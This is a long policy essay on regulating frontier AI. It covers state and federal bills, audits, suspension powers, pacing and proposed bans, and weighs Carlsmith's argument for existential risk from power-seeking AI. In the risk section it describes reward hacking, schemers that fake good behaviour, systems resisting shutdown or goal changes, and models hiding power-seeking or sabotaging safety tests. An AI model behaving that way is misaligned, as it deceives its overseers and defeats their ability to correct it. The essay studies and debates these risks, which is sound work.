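For now, Winter and Bullock would require little more than disclosure and put most of the effort into making government competent. Their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", starts from the possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, so detailed rules written today would probably be wrong. But hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will be unprepared when it arrives.

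They therefore propose confidential reports to a federal agency, legal protection for employees who warn the government about dangers, and more government testing of models. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The whistleblower proposal would fill a gap in SB 53, whose new protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks. An engineer who discovered a danger in another team's model might not be protected.

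They also want agencies rather than legislators to define which models a law covers. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature.

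The essay's best argument against accelerationists concerns nuclear technology. Winter and Bullock accept that overregulating nuclear power probably caused many deaths through air pollution, but almost nobody therefore thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as Winter and Bullock expect, governments will regulate it at some point, so accelerationists should prefer a competent regulator to one acting out of fear.

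An accelerationist could reply that an agency with experts and legal powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock observe that regulation is hard to undo. Their views on small probabilities are also in tension. They think a 5% chance of a useful result would justify almost any public spending because the stakes are so high, but they reject the argument that a small chance of extinction justifies restricting AI. They argue that AI might also prevent catastrophes such as pandemics, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries. The distinction is fair, since wasting money does less harm than delaying a cure, but it does not help much if the dangerous systems arrive before the new agency understands them.

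### Audits

If a law requires only disclosure, officials have to trust what the company says about itself. Illinois' SB 315, which lawmakers passed in 2026, adds outside audits. Obernolte and Trahan have tried to add audits to federal law.

Their first attempt was a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry critics complained of its "aggressive auditing regime", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against the three-year freeze. In July the sponsors introduced a much narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts the developers of models above 10^26 operations into tiers according to their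 revenue and spending over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
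- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough.

A company might promise to test once a year whether its models can help with bioweapons, and do so. It would pass the annual audit even if its models improved so quickly that yearly testing was useless, but the licensed organisation could point this out. That organisation would have access to unredacted records, report at least every six months, and cover models that the company uses internally and has not released. Covering internal models matters for loss of control, because a dangerous system could cause trouble inside the developer's own data centres before the developer releases it.

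The bill also covers near misses that California's law does not, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

Schruers' objection to audits is that lawmakers have not settled what an auditor would measure. The bill has a formal answer: precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That is easy to write down but very hard to apply to extinction. Suppose a model promises $50 billion of benefits, and we value each of the world's 8 billion lives at $10 million. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected loss is

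8 billion × 0.000001 × $10 million = $80 billion

and the model fails. If the chance is one in ten million, the loss is $8 billion and the model passes easily. No auditor can tell these two probabilities apart. In practice, auditors would have to look at more concrete questions, such as whether the developer could detect a model that was sabotaging its tests.

Fiefia, the Utah legislator, worries that companies would choose and pay their own auditors. The bill forbids payments that depend on the findings, and an auditor can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe. But injured people could sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct, which removes one reason for it to be careful. The bill also doesn't penalise a developer for rejecting an auditor's advice, though the developer must describe its response and the auditor must give an opinion on it.

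Another weakness is that officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, as Winter and Bullock's DeepSeek example suggests they might, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

In exchange for these duties, the original bill would have preempted state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. This preemption was narrower than the June freeze but had no end date. A company with $600 million in revenue that had spent $900 million on AI development would no longer have had to publish a framework under California law, and it would have fallen below the federal tier that requires one.

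Trahan's rewrite of November 19 replaces this with floor preemption, under which "more protective" state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state might demand incident reports within 24 hours but require no audits, and a court would have to decide whether to compare the state and federal laws as a whole or clause by clause.

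### Powers to stop a model

An audit can reveal a danger that the developer refuses to deal with. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

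Accelerationists have good reason to fear such a power. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a secretary could argue that a risk is present even if no disaster is close. A company could not normally challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it. But the Commerce Department's directive against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that companies can face sudden restrictions without such a law. The bill would make its procedure the only legal way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, although an official could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

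According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, plans to push a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. This would help if a system malfunctioned on its developer's own computers, but would do little about copies elsewhere.

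The European Commission can already require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the company's revenue. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Winter and Bullock note that developers who follow it must provide much more detail than the American state laws require, including a report on how each model follows the company's safety framework, and must send some of the documents to a regulator. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers.

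Critics say Europe is regulating an industry it does not have. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, urged the EU in a review of its competitiveness to focus on catching up with American and Chinese innovation. Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice in 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. For existential risk, the more serious limitation is that a company can keep a model out of Europe and continue developing it in the United States.

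### Pacing

The rules described so far each apply to one developer or one model at a time. They do not limit the overall speed of development, and a government that can safely inspect this year's models may not understand next year's. Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it, to give safety research and public institutions more time.

Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs would otherwise quadruple every year, and a rule limits it to doubling. After three years the largest run would be 8 times its original size instead of 64 times. Each level of computation would take twice as long to reach. The delay would reduce risk only if people used the extra time well. The limit could also leave companies with a stock of unused chips, and frontier AI would then advance suddenly when the limit ended.

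Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, addresses the American side of the problem in *How to Pace the US Frontier*.

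The second step is the most awkward because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from jointly restricting what they produce. Winter and Bullock suggest legal protection for developers that share safety information, but an agreement on speed would need a much broader exemption. Andreessen would see this as the government-protected cartel he warned about, and his objection would have some merit if the largest companies set the pace themselves. A government limit that applied to every developer would be fairer, but it would bring the state much closer to managing the industry. An American limit would not bind Chinese developers unless their government agreed to one too.

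### Prohibition

The superintelligence statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement leaves open who would judge the consensus and how to enforce the ban. It is better understood as a claim that the burden is on developers to show that superintelligence is safe before they build it.

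Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that, Crowell & Moring report, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban might already apply to existing models. Winter and Bullock cite engineers at some leading companies who say that AI writes most of the code for the next generation of systems. Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, also plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

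In November 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement meant to solve the problem of enforcement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Countries would register any group of chips more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100s and place it under inspection. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better methods would otherwise make the limit ineffective. Countries that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions, and in extreme cases the coalition could stop a dangerous project by force.

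If it worked, this treaty would reduce the risk from new frontier models more than any other proposal discussed here, because nobody could legally train them. It would also sacrifice the most. Its limit on training computation is well below what outside researchers estimate went into GPT-4 in 2023, so the world would forgo many useful models along with the dangerous ones. Andreessen exaggerates when he warns that a ban would require a totalitarian world government, because inspectors can check chips without monitoring private communications. But the restrictions on research would seriously limit intellectual freedom, and they would be harder to verify than the number of chips in a building. Winter and Bullock think a treaty of this kind is a bad idea and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. MIRI replies that political reality does not change what it would take to survive. That is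 a good reason to keep arguing for a treaty, but it does little to help a legislator decide what to do this year.

### One company under each regime

Suppose a company has earned $600 million in each of the last three years and has spent $2 billion on AI development over the same period. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell it in California, New York and Europe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would be a large developer but not a very large one.

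| Regime | What the company must do | When | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based regulation | Obey general law; nothing specific to building models | Courts act mainly after harm | No AI regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and a report on the model; report critical incidents | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | No one under this law; the state can seek fines |
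| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosures; register with a state office | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | No one on grounds of danger; the state can seek fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Register; publish a framework and a report on the model; hire an annual auditor; report critical incidents | Framework and first audit within a year of the law passing; incidents within 72 hours | The Secretary of Commerce, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
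| FRONTIER Act, November version | Wider incident reports; disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement; obey stricter state laws too | Full text not released | Full text not released |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; test the model and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations | The Commission, within the EU market |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Stop advanced development | Until a federal agency exists | Congress, by passing the law |
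| MIRI's agreement | Not train the model, which is 200 times over the limit | Before training begins | The governments that join |

Most of these regimes would give the company time to fix a problem, but only the last two would prevent it from training the model. Checks before release may be enough if the main danger is that criminals will misuse a released model, but they would come too late for a model that escaped during training.

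### Disagreements among supporters

Winter and Bullock argue that people who want a ban should still support transparency and reporting laws, because these can pass now and do not rule out stronger measures later. This is usually right, but it depends on the law's other provisions. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from strengthening their own audit rules, so a supporter of regulation could reasonably have opposed it as too weak to justify that restriction. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

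The more personal disagreement is about Anthropic, which warns that AI could be catastrophic while building some of the world's most powerful models. The company argues that others would build them anyway, and that a careful developer at the frontier can study the most capable models, show competitors that safety measures are affordable, and speak to legislators with more authority than an outsider. Its support for SB 53 is an example of that authority, since legislators could no longer assume that every large developer thought such a law unworkable.

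MIRI rejects this defence because it believes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so even a careful company will fail. Anthropic's models also push its competitors to release better ones, which speeds up the race it complains about. Accelerationists such as Sacks accuse the company of spreading fear to obtain rules that suit it.

Sacks's accusation is a weak objection to SB 53, because the law applies to Anthropic and not to its small competitors. MIRI's accusation is harder to answer. Anthropic's strategy is defensible if its presence makes binding rules more likely, or if its safety research helps more than its competition hurts, but much less so if Anthropic only becomes a slightly more careful participant in the same race. Someone who accepts the strategy should therefore judge the company largely by whether it supports rules strict enough to stop its own models.

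## The argument that unregulated AI could cause an existential catastrophe

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI is that companies will build AI systems more capable than people, that some of those systems will have goals nobody intended (misalignment), and that people will be unable to stop them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two of the argument's central ideas in 2012. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth.

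Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the version that is easiest to argue with, because he splits it into six premises and a critic has to say which one is false. By 2070, he suggests:

1. Companies will be able to build, at an affordable price, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
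2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to release.
4. Some systems will seek power after their release and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
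6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true. Most of the dispute is about premises 3, 4 and 5.

### Why training may produce the wrong goals

To build a frontier model, engineers set up billions of numbers, and an automatic process adjusts them until the model performs well. Engineers do not write the model's goals into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares call such models "grown, not crafted", and Lawfare identifies this as one of the core sources of danger in their account.

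One problem is that training may reward the wrong thing. Carlsmith describes an AI system that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. The problem remains when humans judge the results. When people rewarded another system for grasping an object, it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp it.

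An AI system may learn the wrong goal even if its reward is perfect. If engineers train a system to leave mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit, a system that heads for exits and one that heads for green arrows will get identical scores. The engineers will not discover which one they have until somebody moves the arrow. Human evolution is a common comparison. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet many of their descendants use contraception. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the book as concluding that training an AI system does not let anyone predict what goals it will have much later, when it is far more powerful.

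Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct the goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A program designed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets better at the game. The thesis counters the hope that a brilliant machine would have to be kind, but it is only about what is possible and gives no reason to think that training is likely to produce an unkind one. Today's language models also understand human values quite well, which makes Bostrom's examples of machines that count grains of sand seem dated. Carlsmith answers that understanding what people want is different from pursuing it, and a fraudster, for example, can do the first without the second.

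The argument needs only a system that reliably steers towards some outcome and changes its plan when somebody gets in the way. Such a system could harm people without being alive or feeling anything. In his essay for a16z, Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is not alive and has no more goals than a toaster. But a chess program is not alive either, and it still captures its opponent's pieces to win.

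Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* gives a better version of the objection, arguing that language models merely predict text and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are traditional software, which engineers can read. That was a fair description of many early agents, but it is now the most outdated of the objections to premise 3. Developers now train the models themselves to complete long tasks by rewarding successful attempts, so much of the planning takes place inside the trained network, where nobody can read it like ordinary code.

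An objection to "counting arguments" has held up much better. These arguments concern schemers, models that fake good behaviour to pursue their own goals later. Proponents argue that almost any long-term goal could lead a model to behave well in training, because good behaviour gets it released, while only a few goals would lead it to behave well for honest reasons. They conclude that there are more possible schemers than honest models, so training will probably produce a schemer.

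In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on anything new. They discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, and the number of possible rules that fit all 992 examples is more than 430 million digits long. Nearly all of those rules give nonsense for the other pairs, but the network still learned to add, because training does not choose at random among them.

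Belrose and Pope are right that a count of possible goals is not a probability, and they report that Carlsmith himself called a looser version of the argument "not especially principled". But their example of a network that learns addition and handles new sums as it did the old ones does not show that training avoids schemers. A schemer would be just as consistent, since it would have the same goal before and after release and would change only its behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such a model.

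Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, also considers the counting arguments invalid, and he worries that activists in Washington are basing policy proposals on unsound reasoning. His criticism is a bigger problem for MIRI than for the supporters of SB 53. A law requiring companies to publish their safety tests is sensible even if schemers are unlikely, whereas a worldwide halt to frontier training is hard to justify unless something like the full argument is correct.

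### Why many goals make power useful

A system with the wrong goal might still be fairly harmless. Carlsmith imagines one that manages an electrical grid and keeps sending all the electricity to one town, but never considers seizing power to continue doing so. For the argument to work, misaligned systems must also seek power, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate claim.

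The reason to expect it is Bostrom's second idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate steps help with almost any final goal. A system trying to prove a difficult theorem cannot do so after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even with no survival instinct. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal, and more computing power would help it too. Carlsmith gives a small example from OpenAI, whose researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world. They rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding each other, but the agents learned to seize and lock down the movable blocks and ramps, because whoever controlled those tended to win.

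Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, objected in 2019 that people crave power because of their evolutionary history, which machines do not share. This misses Bostrom's argument, which is that machines would want power because it is useful. Carlsmith raises a stronger, related objection. Engineers can penalise power-seeking whenever they see it in training, and that might be enough to prevent it, whereas human evolution did not involve any such effort to remove ambition. This hope is reasonable, and nothing AI models can do in 2026 refutes it, but engineers can penalise only the power-seeking they detect, so a sufficiently capable model might learn to hide it.

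Another objection is that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this is because power is usually hard to get. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If he is right, the danger depends on how easily an AI system can gain power as well as on its goals.

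Developers could also make power less useful to their systems. A system whose goals extend only five minutes ahead gains little from a plan that takes years, and one that is skilled at chemistry but poor at hacking would have trouble seizing power. Carlsmith thinks both restrictions would help. But customers want AI to run long projects and to be good at many things, so a developer that accepted these limits would risk losing business to one that did not.

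### Whether people could correct a failure

People have made most technologies safer by learning from accidents. Carlsmith expects something similar with AI, at least for a while. For example, a system might steal money or take over some infrastructure, people would contain it, and recalls, laws and treaties would follow. He notes that nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power.

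AI could be harder to correct than a hazard such as radioactive waste, because a misaligned system might work against the people correcting it. A misaligned system with long-term goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, and until then its record would look exactly like a safe system's. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the former OpenAI researcher Adler explains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider alignment impossible. They think researchers may get only one attempt with a superintelligence, because a failed attempt could kill the people who would have made the second. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the outcome they expect by default.

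Andreessen asks what could falsify such a claim, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers neither clear premises nor a theory that data could refute. This is a serious criticism of the confidence in the book's title, since nobody can safely build a superintelligence to test it. It is much less damaging to Carlsmith's argument, which evidence could weaken. Premise 3, for example, would be weaker if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings and kept finding the intended ones. Andreessen's confidence that people will keep control of superhuman systems is equally untested.

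Many older versions of the argument depend on AI systems improving themselves so fast that nobody has time to react. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing partly that good ideas become harder to find. For instance, the semiconductor industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s to maintain the same rate of progress.

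If AI systems do all AI research, whether progress speeds up depends on how much more work each doubling in research speed needs than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If the next needs twice as much work, it will also take 12 months, because the systems now work twice as fast, and progress will be steady. If it needs three times as much work, it will take 18 months, and progress will slow. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it will take 9 months, and the one after that less than 7. The pace will then keep rising until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips.

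Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. The engineers who say that AI already writes most of their code have shown that it can speed up one part of the work, but experiments still require chips and time. Thorstad's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt that there will be an explosion in capabilities, although it is no longer safe to assume that AI will contribute little to AI research. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on an explosion. Fast progress makes premise 5 more likely, but he thinks slow progress could also end badly if competition kept pushing companies to release systems they could not control.

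In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They also argue that companies have commercial reasons to keep unreliable systems under control. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records, for example, fell behind.

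They are probably right about hospitals and banks. Their argument is weaker for frontier AI companies, because they adopt their own tools almost immediately and give them access to valuable computers. The car comparison also depends on failures being visible. A robotaxi hitting a pedestrian makes the news the same day, but people may not notice when a model sabotages a safety test.

### Multiplying the premises

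Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far | How regulation could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | Hardly at all, short of a limit on training |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | 80% | 52% | Licences or liability could make them less profitable |
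| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% | Testing and audits could make unsafe ones less tempting |
| 4. Some do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Release checks and incident reports could catch problems early |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | Emergency powers could help contain a failure |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Not at all |

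Carlsmith's result is about 5%. He doubts premise 2 a little because a collection of specialised tools might do the work as well as a planning system. He gives premise 3 a 40% probability because he hopes ordinary testing will expose many problems before release. He is no more confident of premise 5, because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far short of ending human power.

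For most people, premise 6 is true almost by definition. The founders of e/acc are an exception because they would welcome non-biological successors. Carlsmith grants that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, but he wants people to make that choice deliberately and with some understanding of it.

An accelerationist might reject only premise 3, arguing that companies will learn to align AI as they learned to make other products work. Lowering that premise from 40% to 5% cuts the total from 5.1% to 0.6%. A pessimist who raised it to 95% would get 12.2%, still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, because Carlsmith's other five estimates are unchanged. A total of 90% would require the six estimates to average more than 98%.

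Pessimists reply that the format is biased. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate, and the catastrophe could happen in ways that the six premises leave out. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* proposes asking how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how they might avoid one. If that took six separate successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of achieving all six would be only 26%. Both calculations are valid. The choice between them depends on whether safety or disaster requires more things to happen, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

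Carlsmith warns readers to treat his figures as tentative. Using low and high estimates for the premises, he got overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk, and he admits that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

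In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Events since then bear mainly on the first two. Companies are spending enormous sums on agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so premise 2 is now hard to doubt and premise 1 looks much more likely than in 2021. If both were certain and nothing else changed, his original estimate would nearly double, to 9.9%. The risk might be higher still, because Carlsmith took some comfort in having 50 years to work on alignment. If powerful systems arrive much sooner, researchers will have had less time to make premise 3 false.

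### Misuse

Misuse of AI could lead to catastrophe even if no AI is misaligned. Suppose 1,000 people know how to make a deadly pathogen, and one person in a million would want to release it. The chance that anyone has both the knowledge and the desire is about 0.1%. If AI models gave the same knowledge to 10 million people, about ten of them would want to release the pathogen. This estimate is crude, because making a pathogen also requires a laboratory and practical skill, but it shows how wider access to knowledge can create a danger even if the share of people who want to cause harm stays the same.

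Andreessen accepts that bad people will misuse AI, and his claim that AI has no wants does not address that risk. A better objection to the misuse argument is that most attacks would fall far short of extinction. To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach remote islands and get past every quarantine, and few terrorists want to kill their own supporters. An existential catastrophe might more plausibly come from a dictator using AI to make a regime permanent, because the dictator would gain from it.

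### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that involves no AI rebellion or terrorist attack. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need human labour to function. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A person can buy a cup of coffee because somebody else was willing to pay for that person's work.

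If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that did not. Workers would lose their wages and then much of their influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care about its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to lobby against attempts to protect people's place in the economy. The law already slightly favors AI, since employers must pay payroll taxes and provide safe working conditions for human workers but have almost no such obligations for AI systems. The outcomes range from people staying rich while their share of wealth and power shrinks towards nothing, to businesses run by AI outbidding people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live.

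Andreessen's essay for a16z gives the standard reply that machines have never caused lasting mass unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money for other things, which creates new jobs. If AI replaced all human labour, he argues, prices would fall almost to zero and consumers' spending power would soar. The historical record supports him so far, but his claim about spending power is doubtful. Low prices help only people who have an income, and if human labour were worth almost nothing, income would depend on owning shares or on the generosity of the state.

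That dependence might not be fatal. Pensioners do not work, yet they are rich and powerful in most democracies because they vote and own property. Norway has lived partly on oil money for decades without giving up elections. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners can rely on a society that still needs workers and soldiers. They may be right, but their scenario requires several institutions to fail together over many years, while people can see it happening and still vote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Gradual disempowerment is a reasonable worry, but it is a more speculative forecast than misuse.

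It is also a poor argument for most of the rules that Congress and the states have considered. An auditor could correctly find every frontier model safe and still do nothing to stop the process. The more natural remedies concern taxes, the ownership of AI companies, and which government decisions must continue to be made by people.

### From risk to regulation

None of this shows that AI needs regulation. Carlsmith deliberately leaves aside the question of what to do. He counts regulation and liability among the reasons companies might hold back an unsafe system, so his 5% estimate already allows for them to some extent and does not measure the risk from unregulated AI.

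Supporters of regulation therefore need a seventh premise, that the rules they want would make catastrophe less likely. For example, if release checks and incident reports reduced the probability of premise 4 from 65% to 50%, and better emergency powers reduced that of premise 5 from 40% to 30%, Carlsmith's overall estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3%. But rules can also have unintended effects, which some critics think would raise the risk.

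Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that campaigners against AI risk have a record of causing what they fear. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by the organisation that became MIRI, and Yudkowsky's writing about the power of AI inspired the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects that if the campaigners now convince Washington that AI will decide the future of humanity, the government will develop it for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies. He also doubts that delay would help, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and the government may be less competent if superintelligence arrives five years later.

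The history is embarrassing for MIRI, but it is a better argument against the warnings of 2013 than against the laws of 2026. Governments and investors already know that AI is powerful, so staying quiet now would achieve little. Landau-Taylor says that nobody can explain why going slower would lead to more care, but a fairly simple explanation is that researchers can use the time to study weaker systems before anybody builds stronger ones. He is right that this is only an opportunity, which a government could waste. His own remedy is to make institutions more competent, which Winter and Bullock also want.

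Regulation might also concentrate power. Andreessen compares campaigners for AI safety to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and self-interested companies to the bootleggers who profited from it. He points to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and says the same banks are now much larger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few organisations are allowed to hold powerful models, a failure or betrayal at one of them does more damage, and fewer outsiders can build defences. Concentrated power matters more for existential risk than higher prices do, because a government that licensed every frontier model would be well placed to misuse one.

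The strength of this objection depends on the rule. The cost of chips already limits frontier training to a handful of companies, and a law that makes them publish safety tests gives the public more power over them. Licensing is more worrying, and MIRI's treaty more worrying still, because both would give officials a great deal of control. Courts, published reasons and time limits on emergency orders would reduce the danger of abuse but not remove it.

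Finally, strict rules in one country might send development to less careful places. Suppose the risk without regulation is 5%, American rules would halve the risk from the development that stays, and development that moves abroad becomes twice as dangerous. If a share *s* of it moves, the total risk is

(1 − *s*) × 2.5% + *s* × 10%

which equals 5% when *s* is one third. With these invented figures, the rules make the world safer if less than a third of frontier development leaves, and more dangerous if more than a third does. An opponent of regulation therefore has to show more than that some companies would move. Many would have little reason to, because a rule can apply to any model sold in the United States, wherever its developer trained it. The harder case is a foreign rival that never depended on American customers and gains ground while American companies wait for approval.

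## Competition between companies and with China

American developers also have rivals at home who may not wait for them, and this competition could make them careless. A developer keeps the profit from releasing a model early, while the rest of the world bears nearly all of the loss if the model causes a catastrophe. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and pollution is the usual example.

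A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model before it finishes testing, but doing so carries a one-in-10,000 risk of human extinction. The company's own expected loss is $100 million, so early release looks very profitable. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss to the world's 8 billion people is $8 trillion, 800 times the gain.

The managers of an AI company would die too if AI caused human extinction, which gives them a motive for caution that the owners of a polluting factory lack. But a manager who expects a rival to take the same risk next month may decide that caution wouldn't save anyone.

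### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the result depends on capability rather than on how much safety each team gives up.

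A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

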